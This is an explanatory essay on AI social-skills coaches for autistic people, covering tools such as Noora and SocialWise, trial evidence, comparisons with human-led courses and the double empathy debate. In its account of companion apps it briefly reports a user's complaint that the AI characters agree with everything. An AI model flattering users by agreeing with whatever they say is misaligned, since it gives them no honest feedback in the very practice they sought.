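# Whose social norms an AI social-skills coach should teach

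## How an AI social-skills coach works and where social norms enter it

An AI social-skills coach is software that gives people practice, feedback or advice on how to behave with others. It can be a program designed for that purpose or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT when someone asks it how to word an awkward email. Many of these tools are for autistic people. Autism is a developmental condition that affects communication, thinking, the senses and social behaviour. *NeuroBridge* (2025), a paper on a tool for non-autistic users, lists a direct conversational style and literal language among the key traits of autism.

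A coach needs a social norm, or shared expectation about how to behave, to tell a user that one reply is better than another. Two such norms are answering a complaint with sympathy and looking at the person who is speaking. The coach turns norms into a verdict using a scoring standard, which can be a rule, a set of examples, or a judge. Users see the verdict but may never see the standard.

A neurotypical person has the kind of mind that most people have and that most schools and employers assume. Neurodivergent people have minds that work differently from the majority's, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia. Research on AI coaches is mostly about autism, and its results may not carry over to the other conditions. Masking, or camouflaging, means hiding autistic traits or imitating non-autistic behaviour to be accepted. The double empathy problem is the thesis that autistic and non-autistic people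 misunderstand each other, so a failed conversation is not the autistic person's failure alone. Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroWise* that most practical help still goes into training autistic people.

### Three uses and the tools that serve them

People use AI coaches to practise conversation, to read emotions and to learn how a workplace expects them to behave.

Conversation practice has the longest history of the three. *Lilo* (2026), a paper on a practice tool for children, traces it back to automated trainers that gave feedback on speaking volume, pitch and eye contact. Large language models then turned role-play from a scripted exercise into open dialogue. This made practice more lifelike but the norm harder to inspect. Anyone can look up the volume that triggered feedback in an older trainer, but a language model has no equivalent setting for what sounds caring.

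Emotion-reading tools estimate what a person feels from signals such as facial expression or pulse. The review *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder* describes smart glasses, watches and sensors that track emotions as they happen and prompt wearers to manage their responses.

In workplace coaching, the standard is nominally the employer's. Autism Together's *Pathway to Work participants help shape employment skills tech* (2026) describes autistic jobseekers trying out talking avatars for rehearsing workplace conversations. A University of Maryland project aims to address unwritten rules, such as speaking differently to a peer than to the chief executive, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Tech Tool Aims to Make Workplaces More Inclusive for Autistic People*. Coaching can also target nonverbal behavior. In *Behavioral Intervention for Adults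 With Autism on Distribution of Attention*, Tepencelik, Wei and colleagues (2024) used head position to estimate where autistic adults directed their attention in three-way conversations, then gave each of them feedback.

AI social-skills coaches differ in how much their makers fix in advance. Noora, a chatbot built for this training at Stanford University, is one of the more tightly controlled. It presents one statement, takes one reply and grades it. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, by its developers Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, explains that they deliberately ruled out free conversation, partly so that users would not treat the program as a friend. In their randomized trial, four weeks of practice raised users' scores in conversation with a human partner.

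Role-play apps are less structured. *SocialWise* (Tang, 2025) presents a browser app in which the user picks a scene, such as ordering food or joining a group, and acts it out with a language model by text or voice. A second component then retrieves passages from a collection of autism-therapy documents and uses them to comment on the user's tone and engagement and suggest other phrasings. (The company dfusion is developing a different product with the same name.) Thirty-four autistic adults tried Tang's app and rated its helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5. The rating is a good sign for the interface, but participants could give it after a single role-play, so it is weak evidence of whether the advice suited their lives.

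Skill Coach, from the Israeli startup Arrows, put an avatar on screen and used symbols to correct the user mid-conversation. According to NoCamels' *Autistic People Practice Their Social Skills With AI Avatars* (2023), a plus sign meant "say more" and a question mark meant "ask a follow-up question". Afterwards the app gave written feedback, which could include that a response was rude and that the next one should be less direct. Arrows was then preparing its first user trials, and the investor database Startupim lists the company as still pre-funding, so Skill Coach is more useful as an example of a design than as a product with a record.

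General chatbots have no curriculum. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) found that autistic users ask ChatGPT to explain subtext and make their messages sound professional. The title quotes a user and implies a norm about whose words sound human. Other autistic users rehearse with companion apps. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, one man said such an app was "like a training ground", but complained that its characters say yes to everything. An app that agrees with everything still applies a standard to what users say, though a lenient one.

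### The coaching loop

The purpose-built tools follow the same loop. Someone chooses a scenario, the user replies, the software scores the reply, and the user gets feedback, often with a model answer, before trying again. Each step involves a value judgment, whether or not the designers treated it as one.

Choosing the scenario means deciding which situations count as problems. Koegel's team prepared about 330 opening statements, some with a language model's help, and edited each one until it called for an empathetic response. Koegel told Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, that other Noora modules cover asking questions, giving compliments and "talking the right amount". The right amount of talk depends a good deal on who is listening. SocialWise leaves the choice of scenario partly to users, who can type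 in their own situations. In *GenRole* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the teachers of autistic children make that choice.

Before the user replies, the coach's design has determined who has to change. Noora, SocialWise and Skill Coach all teach the autistic person, and none of them teaches the colleague who made the remark how to interpret an unusual answer. NeuroWise teaches neurotypical people instead. Tang and colleagues had 30 neurotypical adults chat with "Alex", a simulated autistic partner whose Friday pizza routine the user has just disrupted by bringing home Thai food. Half of the participants also saw a bar showing Alex's stress, an explanation of what Alex might be feeling, and suggestions for what to write next.

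Changing who the learner is does not remove the scoring standard, though. Alex's stress bar moves according to whether a language model classifies the user's message as, for example, "validation" or "pressure". The developers checked the bar against two human raters and left the involvement of autistic collaborators to future work, so autistic people did not set that standard either. Some would reject coaching in either direction. In *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026), A4A Ontario, a self-advocacy group in which disabled people speak for themselves about what they need, objects to such chatbots in autism therapy altogether.

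In Noora, GPT-4 judged the replies, using instructions and a few difficult sample replies with the feedback the team wanted for each. Human evaluators scored the separate test conversations under a fairly generous rule that required a relevant remark showing understanding or offering comfort or support. For example, "Bummer" passed as an answer to a colleague's terrible day, but "Uh huh" failed.

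Two human raters reviewed 300 of Noora's gradings and agreed with 85% of them. In one of the disputed cases, a participant answered the statement "I've been feeling really stressed out lately" with "Sorry to hear that. Me too." Both raters accepted the reply, but GPT-4 marked it wrong for turning attention to the participant with "Me too". Koegel and colleagues concede that Noora was stricter than clinicians, who often reward an attempt. The case also suggests that a norm can enter a coach through the language model, or through a handful of examples, even when the people in charge would not have enforced it.

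After the score, the coach shows a model answer, which in Noora's case the research team wrote. *Noora*, a post on the autistic-run blog Autism Answers Back, reads these answers as mainstream American conversational style, though it acknowledges that the paper never describes them that way. It calls for autistic-authored answers and a choice of styles. Twenty autistic people tried the program before the trial and prompted changes, and Koegel told Dolan that both autistic and neurotypical people had tested the statements and sample responses. Testing an answer is still a smaller role than writing one. dfusion went further and took on an autistic scriptwriter for its training videos, according to KTDRR's profile *AJ Tanksley*. SocialWise's answers in effect come from whoever wrote the therapy documents. Skill Coach's come from the makers of an "evidence-based international program" that NoCamels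 does not name.

The user then tries again until they meet some definition of success. A rising Noora score means that the user more often says what a listener is supposed to find comforting. Autism Answers Back objects that nobody measured whether the conversations felt better to the autistic participants or left them less lonely. The objection is partly unfair, because the trial did ask participants about their confidence and satisfaction, but the main outcome was the evaluators' count of correct replies. On AutChat, an online discussion run by autistic people, theoriesofminds (2016), in *Learning social skills*, instead defines social skills as those that help people interact more effectively, and asks members which "anti-skills" they learned and later found unhelpful. A user who scores perfectly but now dreads the lunch break has not succeeded by that definition.

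*A Brief Assessment of Conversation Skills in Adolescents and Adults* makes a serious case for the clinicians' view that conversation skills may be a prerequisite for acceptance, friendship and work. If so, users have a self-interested reason to care about other people's comfort. Koegel and colleagues add that 51 of 53 people they spoke to said they wanted to improve their socializing, and that Noora accepted many different replies as correct. But people can want to get better at conversation without wanting to learn a particular style, and the "Me too" verdict shows that there were limits to what Noora accepted.

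A general chatbot runs a shortened loop. The user describes a situation, and the chatbot goes straight to a model answer without showing a score. The social norm is implicit in that answer, so it is easy to miss.

### One remark, three replies

Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) quotes one of Noora's opening statements: "I'm feeling really tired lately and it's been so hard to concentrate." Suppose a colleague says this at work, and someone using a coach is considering three replies.

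Reply A offers sympathy and asks a question: "I'm sorry, that sounds rough. Have you been sleeping badly?" Reply B shares a similar experience: "Same here. Last week I read one email four times before it went in." Reply C suggests a practical fix: "Do the report tomorrow morning and leave the easy jobs for this afternoon."

The rankings below are illustrative. Nobody has run these replies through the tools in question.

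| Scoring standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy, then interest in the speaker | A | C | B |
| Showing that the speaker is not alone | B | A | C |
| Plain content that needs no decoding | C | A | B |

The first standard follows Noora's published feedback. Koegel and colleagues give a reply that combined sympathy with a helpful suggestion as an example of a correct answer, so C stays in the middle even without the sympathy. B does what GPT-4 penalized in "Me too", but without the "Sorry to hear that" that preceded "Me too". The human raters might well have accepted B if it had started with those four words.

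The second standard comes from an autistic writer, Emma, who in *Me, Too* describes answering a friend's embarrassing story with a worse one as a way of showing care. The listener looks for a similar experience and shares it to keep the friend company. Channel Kindness' *When Kindness Comes in a Different Language* says that a non-autistic person may hear such a reply as self-centred, while an autistic person may find it warm. Emma also admits that the exchange of stories sometimes gets out of hand, so even by this standard B does not suit every occasion.

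The third standard draws on NeuroBridge, which shows non-autistic users how an autistic person might take their words. Disability Insider reported that it tends to push users towards the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of clear, brief, orderly and unambiguous speech. C leaves nothing to infer, while B depends on the colleague seeing that a story about an email is meant kindly.

A designer could also give the top mark to whatever most people would say. Brewer and colleagues scored written replies roughly this way in 2023, according to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club. Autistic and non-autistic adults' scores mostly overlapped, and the larger difference was that the autistic adults felt less sure of their answers. A user who picks B may therefore know that A is the expected reply.

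### Conventions and norms that protect people

Replies A, B and C differ by convention. A convention is a norm that mainly signals belonging or politeness, and breaking one does little more than surprise or mildly irritate the other person. Eye contact, small talk and the follow-up question are mostly conventions, as is much of what Skill Coach would flag as too direct.

Other norms protect people from harm. Suppose the tired colleague is about to drive a forklift. Somebody should raise the danger, in whatever style comes naturally, and a coach that praised a warm reply but ignored the danger would be a bad one. Or suppose the colleague spoke in confidence, and the user wants help writing a message that passes the remark on to a manager. This could do harm regardless of anyone's neurotype, so a coach has good reason to object even if the user has asked it to leave their style alone.

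It is not always clear whether a remark breaches manners or injures someone. Koegel's team listed "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal" as an inappropriate answer to a colleague's worst day. One listener will find that bracing and another will feel belittled. When an adolescent in the trial typed swear words, Noora responded that they were not acceptable, which is sound advice for most offices but poor advice about how friends talk on many loading docks. If a coach simply marks all of these "incorrect", the user cannot tell a breach of manners from an injury to someone else.

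## Whether practice with a coach helps, and by whose measure

Practice with an AI coach can change how autistic people talk to other people. The best evidence is the randomized trial of Noora, whose users learned to give more replies that its makers consider empathetic. It is much less certain that this improved their lives. Human-led courses have a longer record, but it is similarly uncertain whether they improve participants' lives.

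### The Noora trial

Koegel and colleagues recruited autistic people who had a formal diagnosis, could hold a 20-minute conversation in full sentences and wanted to take part. Each first talked by video with a specialist, who mentioned at least three pieces of bad news, such as waking up with a headache, and two of good news. The team turned away six people who answered more than 60% of these remarks acceptably, because they did not seem to need the training. The final sample was 30 people aged 11 to 35, 26 of them male.

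A computerized coin flip assigned 15 people to the Noora group and 15 to a waiting list. The team asked the Noora group to answer ten of the prepared statements a day, five days a week for four weeks, or 200 in all. Users marked each statement as positive, neutral or negative, then typed or spoke a reply. A correct reply set off confetti on the screen. Twelve of the 15 users did more than the team asked, answering between 259 and 389 statements each.

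After about four weeks, everyone had another video conversation with new remarks, and evaluators again counted the acceptable replies. The Noora group's average had risen from 16.67% to 50.94%, and the waiting-list group's from 28.87% to 31.40%.

Stanford HAI reports a gain of 38 percent, which is the paper's average change of 37.67 percentage points, rounded. (Relative to where it started, the group's score tripled.) But the paper's own averages, 16.67 before and 50.94 after, give a gain of 34.27 points. Nobody dropped out, so the average of the individual gains must equal the gain in the average, and the paper does not explain the mismatch. The gap between the groups is large with either figure.

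In practical terms, the gain is modest. In a conversation with the minimum of five test remarks, one more acceptable reply was worth 20 points, so the average user improved by one or two replies. One participant went from 20% to 100%, while about a third improved only slightly. The team gave a few of those who had gained little another four weeks with Noora, and all of them improved further, though this time without a comparison group.

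A software fault weakened the comparison. The first ten people assigned to Noora saw some statements that did not call for empathy, so the team replaced these participants with ten others matched to people in the control group. Two-thirds of the Noora group therefore seem to have been chosen largely by matching rather than at random. The two groups also started 12 points apart, and people with unusually low scores tend to do better on a second test even without training. Neither problem looks big enough to produce a difference of more than 30 points, but an independent replication would be valuable. Lynn Koegel is a partner in a private autism consultancy and edits the journal that published the trial, although she took no part in the editorial process.

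### What the users had to learn

Noora's users correctly classified statements as good or bad news 93% of the time, which led Koegel and colleagues to suggest that the hard part was putting an empathetic reply into words. They add that reading a sentence may be easier than reading a face and a voice together.

Scores inside the app rose less than scores in conversation. Ten of the 14 users with enough data did better on their last 50 replies than on their first 50, and three did slightly or somewhat worse. One possible reason is that the app prompts users to say how a statement feels and then to reply, whereas a colleague who mentions a headache doesn't ask for a response. Some users may have learned to recognize a passing remark as a cue to respond, as well as what to say next.

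Autistic adults in general may not have much to learn about how to respond to others' emotions. Brewer and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Autistic adults' perspectives on appropriate empathic responses to others' emotions*, showed 63 autistic and 67 non-autistic adults 74 videos of two people interacting. After each video, the viewers described how one person should respond to the other's emotion. The two groups' scores differed slightly, mostly on basic emotions.

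Because the autistic adults were less sure of their answers, Behaviorist Book Club advises practitioners to work on confidence instead of drilling skills. The abstract only partly supports this advice. Neither group was reliably surer of its good answers than of its poor ones, so building someone's confidence could make them surer of poor answers without improving those answers.

Koegel's team selected people for low scores, so we can learn little from Noora's results about autistic people who would have passed the screen. The trial also didn't test non-autistic people on the same conversation. Nobody knows whether a typical non-autistic adult would score 100% or 70%, and without that number a user's 51% is hard to interpret.

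### Three interns in a hospital

A follow-up study that Dolan describes looked at conversation in a workplace rather than on a video call with a specialist. Koegel, Wehman and colleagues tried Noora with three autistic adults aged 19 to 22 on a hospital internship program. The interns practised before or after their shifts, three days a week. During ordinary conversation, their job coaches mentioned making a mistake or feeling overwhelmed, and recorded how the interns answered.

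The study used a multiple-baseline design, in which the interns began training at different times after a period of observation. If each intern's score rises only when that intern's training starts, the rise is unlikely to be due to an outside event, such as the arrival of a friendlier supervisor.

Before the training, one intern responded with empathy about half the time, and his scores then ranged from 75% to 100%. Another intern's scores rose from an average of about 29% to consistently high levels. The remaining intern gave mostly brief, literal replies at first. He improved significantly once the researchers let him dictate his answers, and he eventually reached 90% in conversation. Typing may have been part of his difficulty, which matters for anyone planning a text-only coach. In the earlier trial, however, Koegel and colleagues found no significant link between results and whether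 people typed or spoke.

The hospital study was closer to daily life than the video calls were. But the job coaches both made the remarks and recorded the answers, and interns have good reason to behave especially well with a job coach. Three people are also too few to show how often the training would work.

### Empathy or mimicry

In the randomized trial, nobody asked the conversation partners whether they felt better understood. Participants did complete a questionnaire about how anxious they felt when talking with peers, and Koegel and colleagues report that those scores stayed relatively stable. The researchers did not measure loneliness, friendships or employment, though they name the last two as an important area for future research. They tested participants at the end of the training but not months later, so it is unknown whether the gains lasted.

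Autism Answers Back argues that a program that defines empathy one way and trains people to perform it is "teaching mimicry". The blog objects that only the autistic person adapts, while the grade depends on other people's comfort. It would prefer a version that also taught neurotypical people to recognize autistic forms of empathy.

Some of the trial's examples support the complaint. Koegel and colleagues describe one user's early reply, "I hear ya", as minimal. They praise the same user's later reply to news of a broken vase, in which the user expressed regret, asked about a replacement and suggested that the owner might prefer the new one. The later reply is longer and has the sympathy and the question that Noora's model answers tend to include, but the vase's owner might not find it kinder. The human evaluators also had firm preferences. Their list of unacceptable answers to someone excited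 about a sister's visit includes "I don't get along with my sister", which might be a clumsy attempt to share something personal.

The researchers answer that the participants volunteered. The trial excluded people who were not interested, and two adolescents who declined did not take part. The researchers also discuss the double empathy problem and accept that many autistic people would prefer accommodation to training. Autism Answers Back acknowledges that discussion but replies that the idea did not influence what the researchers measured.

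The blog is right about the measurement. Consent makes it fair to offer the training, but does not show that volunteers got what they came for. Consent also counts for less with an 11-year-old whose parents signed the form. But "mimicry" is too strong a word for what most users probably did. They already knew the news was bad, and someone who recognizes a friend's distress is not faking concern by learning a phrase for responding to it.

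The participants' own opinions were mostly favourable. Fourteen of the 15 Noora users would recommend the program. Eleven said they regularly used the skills and that the skills fitted their conversations, while two disagreed. The number who felt very confident about responding to other people's good or bad fortune rose from two to four, while in the control group it stayed at one. Confidence about starting a conversation hardly changed, with four users feeling insecure or very insecure about it before the training and five afterwards.

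### How human-led courses compare

The natural comparison is PEERS, the Program for the Education and Enrichment of Relational Skills, which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles developed for autistic adolescents. A small group typically meets for 90 minutes a week over 14 weeks. The sessions cover conversation, humour, friendship, rejection and rumours, and the teenagers practise through role play and homework with peers. Their parents attend parallel sessions to learn how to coach them at home.

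PEERS teaches to a standard too, with rules such as "don't be an interviewer". *A randomized controlled trial to examine the effectiveness of the Dutch version* (Idris, van Pelt and colleagues, 2022) reports that the American course recommends looking amazed at gossip about oneself and the Dutch adaptation recommends looking unimpressed, so a teenager who follows one version could break a rule of the other.

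*Impact of social knowledge and skills training based on UCLA PEERS®* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined 21 randomized trials with 1,008 participants and found improvements in knowledge of social skills, the ability to apply them and emotional intelligence. The effect was smallest in East Asia, possibly because the social rules fit poorly there, though the trials also differed in other ways. Only three of the 21 trials gave the control group some other treatment. Most of the rest used a waiting list, as Noora's trial did.

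Knowledge of the rules is the clearest gain. In *Effects of Social Skills Training for Adolescents on the Autism Spectrum*, a Polish trial with 29 participants, the average knowledge score rose from 16.3 to 24.8 with PEERS and from 15.8 to 17.2 on the waiting list. The developers of PEERS also wrote the test, so the gain mainly shows that the teenagers learned what the course taught. The teenagers also reported more get-togethers with peers, but no significant change in conflict. Among the 15 young adults in *Fostering Friendship and Dating Skills Among Adults on the Autism Spectrum*, knowledge rose as well, but get-togethers and self-rated empathy did not improve significantly more than they did on the waiting list, though a trial that small could easily miss a real effect.

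The Dutch trial is a more demanding test because Idris and colleagues compared PEERS with another course of the same length. They assigned 106 adolescents either to PEERS or to group sessions on self-knowledge, planning and difficult emotions. Before and after the course, each adolescent had a three-minute conversation with an unfamiliar non-autistic peer. The people who rated videos of these conversations did not know which course the adolescent had taken.

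Both groups got better at starting and ending the conversation, and both showed more positive emotion and rapport. PEERS had no significant advantage on any observed behaviour, but questionnaires completed by the adolescents and their parents did favour it. The PEERS parents had attended 14 coaching sessions, while the other parents received emailed summaries, so the PEERS parents had more opportunity to notice progress and more reason to hope for it. Teachers, who had not been told which course each pupil attended, saw improvement in both groups and no difference between them. The trial was smaller than planned and many participants missed the later follow-up, so it could have failed to detect a moderate benefit.

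This result is a reason for caution about Noora. Comparison with a waiting list cannot separate the effect of the exercises from that of attention, expectation or having something to do every day. Noora's control group barely improved, so repeating the conversation test does not explain the gain. A fairer test would give the control group a different chatbot, perhaps one that helps with planning. Noora's users might still improve more, because Noora drills the replies that its evaluators count, whereas the Dutch observers rated the conversation more broadly.

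Idris and colleagues also asked both people in each conversation how interested and friendly the other had seemed. In both groups, the adolescents came to feel that their partners were more interested in them. Noora's trial could have included the same questions.

Evidence on wellbeing is thinner. The review *Psychosocial therapeutic approaches for high-functioning autistic adults* lists a trial of PEERS with 22 young adults that found less loneliness in the PEERS group than in the waiting-list group. Behaviorist Book Club's *A double-masked randomised actively controlled trial of KONTAKT™ social skills toolbox* summarizes a 2026 trial by Afsharnejad and colleagues, in which autistic children in Australia joined either a social-skills group called KONTAKT or an art group. The art group did about as well on every outcome except friendship quality, where KONTAKT did better. Many families would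 choose better friendships over a higher skills score. Some of the benefit of such groups may come from regular company, which a person practising alone with a chatbot does not get.

Researchers can also let participants define success. *The Methodological Quality and Intervention Fidelity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, a review of social-skills groups for autistic adolescents, found that more than half of the reported social findings came from the adolescents' own answers immediately after a course. In one study it describes, assessors who did not know which group each adolescent was in measured progress towards social goals that mattered personally to that adolescent, and the skills group made more progress. This is better evidence of usefulness than a test of the course's rules, but it comes from a single study.

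### Other digital training

Reviews of digital training report encouraging results, but few of the programs they cover resemble a conversation coach. In *AΙ-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis (2026) reviewed 24 randomized trials and found gains in skills including attention, memory, emotional regulation and communication. The participants had conditions including autism, ADHD, dyslexia and cognitive impairment. The authors warn against assuming similar effects across diagnoses and call for larger and longer trials.

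Training through games may help younger children more than adolescents. In *The effect of game-based interventions on children and adolescents with autism*, a meta-analysis, it had a large effect on children's social skills across six trials, but the effect across three trials with adolescents was small and not statistically significant. Noora's users were adolescents and young adults, so the results with younger children are weak evidence that Noora works.

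Digital practice may work better as an addition to a human-led course. *Neuroplasticity-Based Targeted Cognitive Training as Enhancement to Social Skills Program* (2026) describes a trial of CICADAS, an app that trains the mental skills behind social learning but does not coach conversation. The 62 autistic adolescents in the trial either took a human-led course, PEERS, with the app or a control activity, or used the app alone. Psychosocial quality of life improved significantly only in the group that combined PEERS with the app. All three groups improved on a general measure of social difficulties. The app-only group was not randomly assigned, so its results are harder to compare.

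People who use a coach alone also lack the parents who support PEERS students between sessions. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Investigating the effectiveness of PEERS©-campus*, Robeson and colleagues (2026) removed the parents' part when they adapted the course for a university, and their six autistic students made only small gains. The sample is too small to show that the missing parents were the reason. Still, a company that sells a coach for people to use alone should not cite courses with group leaders, classmates and parents as evidence that its product works.

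### The case for teaching majority conventions

The strongest argument for this training is that following or breaking a convention has consequences even when the convention has little merit. Dolan writes that small talk helps people gain acceptance at work and that failing to follow unwritten rules can lead to a poor review or dismissal. The Kessler Foundation cites studies in which nearly two out of three autistic adults are unemployed, and it says one big reason is that people misread their communication style. Its researchers study the problem by asking autistic young people to leave voicemails in mock work situations and examining how polite the wording is.

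"Misreading" implies that the listener is partly at fault, and employers could learn to listen better. But a new employee cannot count on that before the first performance review. A supervisor who takes a blunt voicemail as rudeness may misjudge the employee and still decide whether they stay. The employee therefore has good reason to learn what the supervisor expects to hear.

Human help is also scarce. *Understanding the workplace needs of autistic adults in Singapore* reports that autistic employees and their employers value job coaching, which is associated with better retention. But Singapore had only about 200 trained job coaches in 2024, for tens of thousands of people with disabilities. Koegel told Stanford HAI that many people have no access to a face-to-face provider and that providers can be very expensive. A4A Ontario objects to using AI as a replacement for human connection.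 That objection is stronger when an employer or health service buys software to cut staff than when the realistic alternative is no help at all.

Many autistic adults want this help, including the workers in *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024), whose attitudes to using language models for communication advice differed from those of practitioners. Refusing to teach them the majority's conventions would also impose a standard on them, and would leave them to work out by trial and error what their colleagues expect, at the risk of their jobs.

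The argument still lacks evidence about employment. The hospital study was the natural place to look for it, but the results that Dolan describes are about the interns' replies, not about whether they found or kept jobs. Neither Noora study measured the harms of masking, which could offset some of the benefit for a person who has to keep up the learned style all day. For now, a coach's maker can honestly tell a jobseeker that practice may make the expected reply easier to produce, but cannot promise that the reply will help them keep a job.

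## The case against training autistic people to seem non-autistic

Many autistic self-advocates object to the goal of social-skills training. They call it normalization, which means counting it as success when autistic people act more like non-autistic people. A larger or longer trial of Noora would not resolve this objection, because a program can be effective at teaching something people should not have to learn.

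### From behavioural therapy to social-skills training

The objection began with applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a family of therapies that use rewards, and at one time punishments, to change behaviour. According to the *Position Statement* of AT-Autism, a training organisation, practitioners first used ABA with autistic people to replace behaviour they saw as abnormal with behaviour they saw as normal. Some withheld food or gave painful electric shocks. The more extreme practices have largely ended, but self-advocates objected to the aim as well as the methods. In 1993 Jim Sinclair, an early autistic self-advocate, wrote that "my ways of being are not merely damaged versions of yours". Thinking Person's Guide to Autism quotes the line in *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026), its report of a lecture by Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist whom Sinclair influenced.

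The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American organisation that campaigns for autistic people's rights, argues in *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) that applied behaviour analysis (ABA) teaches children to hide their autistic traits, often at the expense of life skills, self-determination and self-esteem. It judges all other therapies by the same standard, whatever they are called.

Two of the practices the network tells providers to avoid closely resemble a social-skills course. One is concentrating on unspecific "social skills" to the detriment of everything else. The other is teaching autistic children that their way of being in social situations is wrong and that they should defer to neurotypical peers. The network says a therapist can teach this without stating it, by always holding up those peers as the example to follow. An AI coach can also teach it this way if its model answers always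 show neurotypical behavior.

But the network does not oppose all teaching. It accepts that autistic children should learn to read when their classmates do, as long as the reason isn't just that their classmates are doing it. It also recommends support for specific aims, such as finding a job. An adult who wants to rehearse for an interview could get help under these rules.

The case against normalization is that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual, that conforming does harm, and that outsiders have no right to set the goal. These claims don't depend on each other. Even if masking turned out to be harmless, for example, a parent would still need a reason to make a child do it.

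### Is the misunderstanding mutual?

In *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, Milton (2012) defined the double empathy problem as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors" that gets worse the more their ways of seeing the world differ.

Milton accepts that autistic people often lack insight into non-autistic people, and says the reverse is equally true. But autistic people run into the problem all the time and have to learn about the majority to get by, whereas most non-autistic people have no pressing need to understand autistic people. Milton suggests that many autistic people have therefore learned more about non-autistic society than its members have learned about them.

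He also denies that social life has a definable set of rules, because people create the subtext of a situation together as they interact. If he is right, no coach can have a complete list of correct replies. That is a reason to distrust a coach that marks an unusual reply as simply wrong, though a learner can still get a good deal from a rough rule, such as offering condolences after a death.

**The story-chain experiment.** Milton's paper, which contained no experiment, attributed the trouble to a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people. If that is right, autistic people should communicate well with each other, and mixed pairs should do worse. *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a version of the game Telephone. A researcher read a surreal story about a bear to one person, who retold it to the next,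 and so on through a chain of eight. The researchers counted how many of the story's 30 details each person passed on. The 72 adults formed nine chains: three autistic, three non-autistic, and three that alternated, starting with a non-autistic person. Everyone knew which kind of chain they were in.

People in the autistic chains passed on 12.96 details on average, and people in the non-autistic chains 12.40, which is not a significant difference. People in the mixed chains passed on only 8.92. Rapport was clearly better in the non-autistic chains than in the mixed ones. There was moderate evidence that it was also better in the autistic chains than in the mixed ones when people rated the person who had told them the story, but no evidence when they rated the person they told it to.

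The experiment was small, and the mixed chains were already behind at the first retelling. Crompton and colleagues write that details then disappeared faster in the mixed chains, but their regression figures imply a slower loss, about 1.6 details per retelling against 2.2 in the non-autistic chains. The mixed chains did, however, keep a smaller share of what the first person passed on, averaging 52% against 59% in the non-autistic chains and 64% in the autistic ones. Still, much of the original gap comes from three non-autistic people who each told the story to an autistic listener. The researchers suggest that these three may have been anxious or may have simplified the story to be helpful. They may also have had worse memories than the people who started the other chains.

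In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton, Foster and colleagues repeated the test with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. The study was a registered report, so the journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, accepted the plan before the researchers had the results. Each chain of six people passed on a factual passage as well as a story.

The loss of information in the mixed chains did not appear again. The data favoured a model that ignored the type of chain, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. Unexpectedly, the autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than the non-autistic chains, but this difference was only just significant.

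Rapport was highest among non-autistic people talking to each other. On a 500-point scale, storytellers in the non-autistic chains rated it about 36 points higher than those in the mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in the autistic chains. Listeners' ratings showed a similar but weaker pattern. Autistic and mixed chains hardly differed, so the prediction that people get on better with others of the same neurotype held only for non-autistic people.

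Knowing a partner's diagnosis was associated with slightly better rapport. Listeners who knew rated rapport about 20 points higher than those who did not. The difference for storytellers was about 18 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Knowing made no appreciable difference to how much information people passed on. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the informed and uninformed groups, so the evidence that disclosure helps is tentative.

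Crompton and colleagues offer several explanations for the change. The new participants were more varied, and retelling a passage is less demanding than a real conversation. The autistic participants were also younger than in 2020 and may have masked more, which could have hidden the mismatch. But the study did not measure masking, which could be used to explain away almost any negative result. The gap appeared in the nine chains of the 2020 study but not in the roughly fifty chains of the new one, so it was probably smaller than it first looked, at least for retelling a story.

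Studies of freer interactions give Milton more support. In *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (Foster, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025), 143 adults built towers in groups of four. The all-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than the mixed groups did. Timing may be part of the reason. *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations Among Autistic–Autistic, Non-Autistic–Non-Autistic, and Mixed-Neurotype Adult Pairs* found that mixed pairs left longer gaps between turns, while pairs of autistic people more often took over from each other without a gap.

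Signals that help in one conversation can be unhelpful in another. de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Communication in Autistic Adults*, describe research in which eye contact and listening noises such as "mm-hm" went with better rapport between non-autistic people, while rapport between autistic people was better when there was less of both. A coach that always rewarded eye contact would therefore give poor advice to an autistic user meeting an autistic friend.

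Outsiders may also be poor judges of how a conversation went. Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023), in *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, showed 102 non-autistic students videos of five-minute first conversations, without telling them who was autistic. On an eight-point scale, the students' enjoyment averaged 4.83 for non-autistic pairs and 3.90 for mixed pairs. Autistic pairs averaged 4.17, not significantly higher than mixed pairs. The people who had talked to the autistic participants tended to rate them more favourably than the students did. Like the students, a coach's judge assesses conversations from the outside, and it could rate the user more harshly than the user's friends or colleagues would.

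Jones and colleagues also cite earlier research in which non-autistic people formed worse first impressions of autistic people based on their manner, but not when reading a transcript of their words. If that holds generally, a coach that improves only the wording of replies may not address the main source of bad first impressions.

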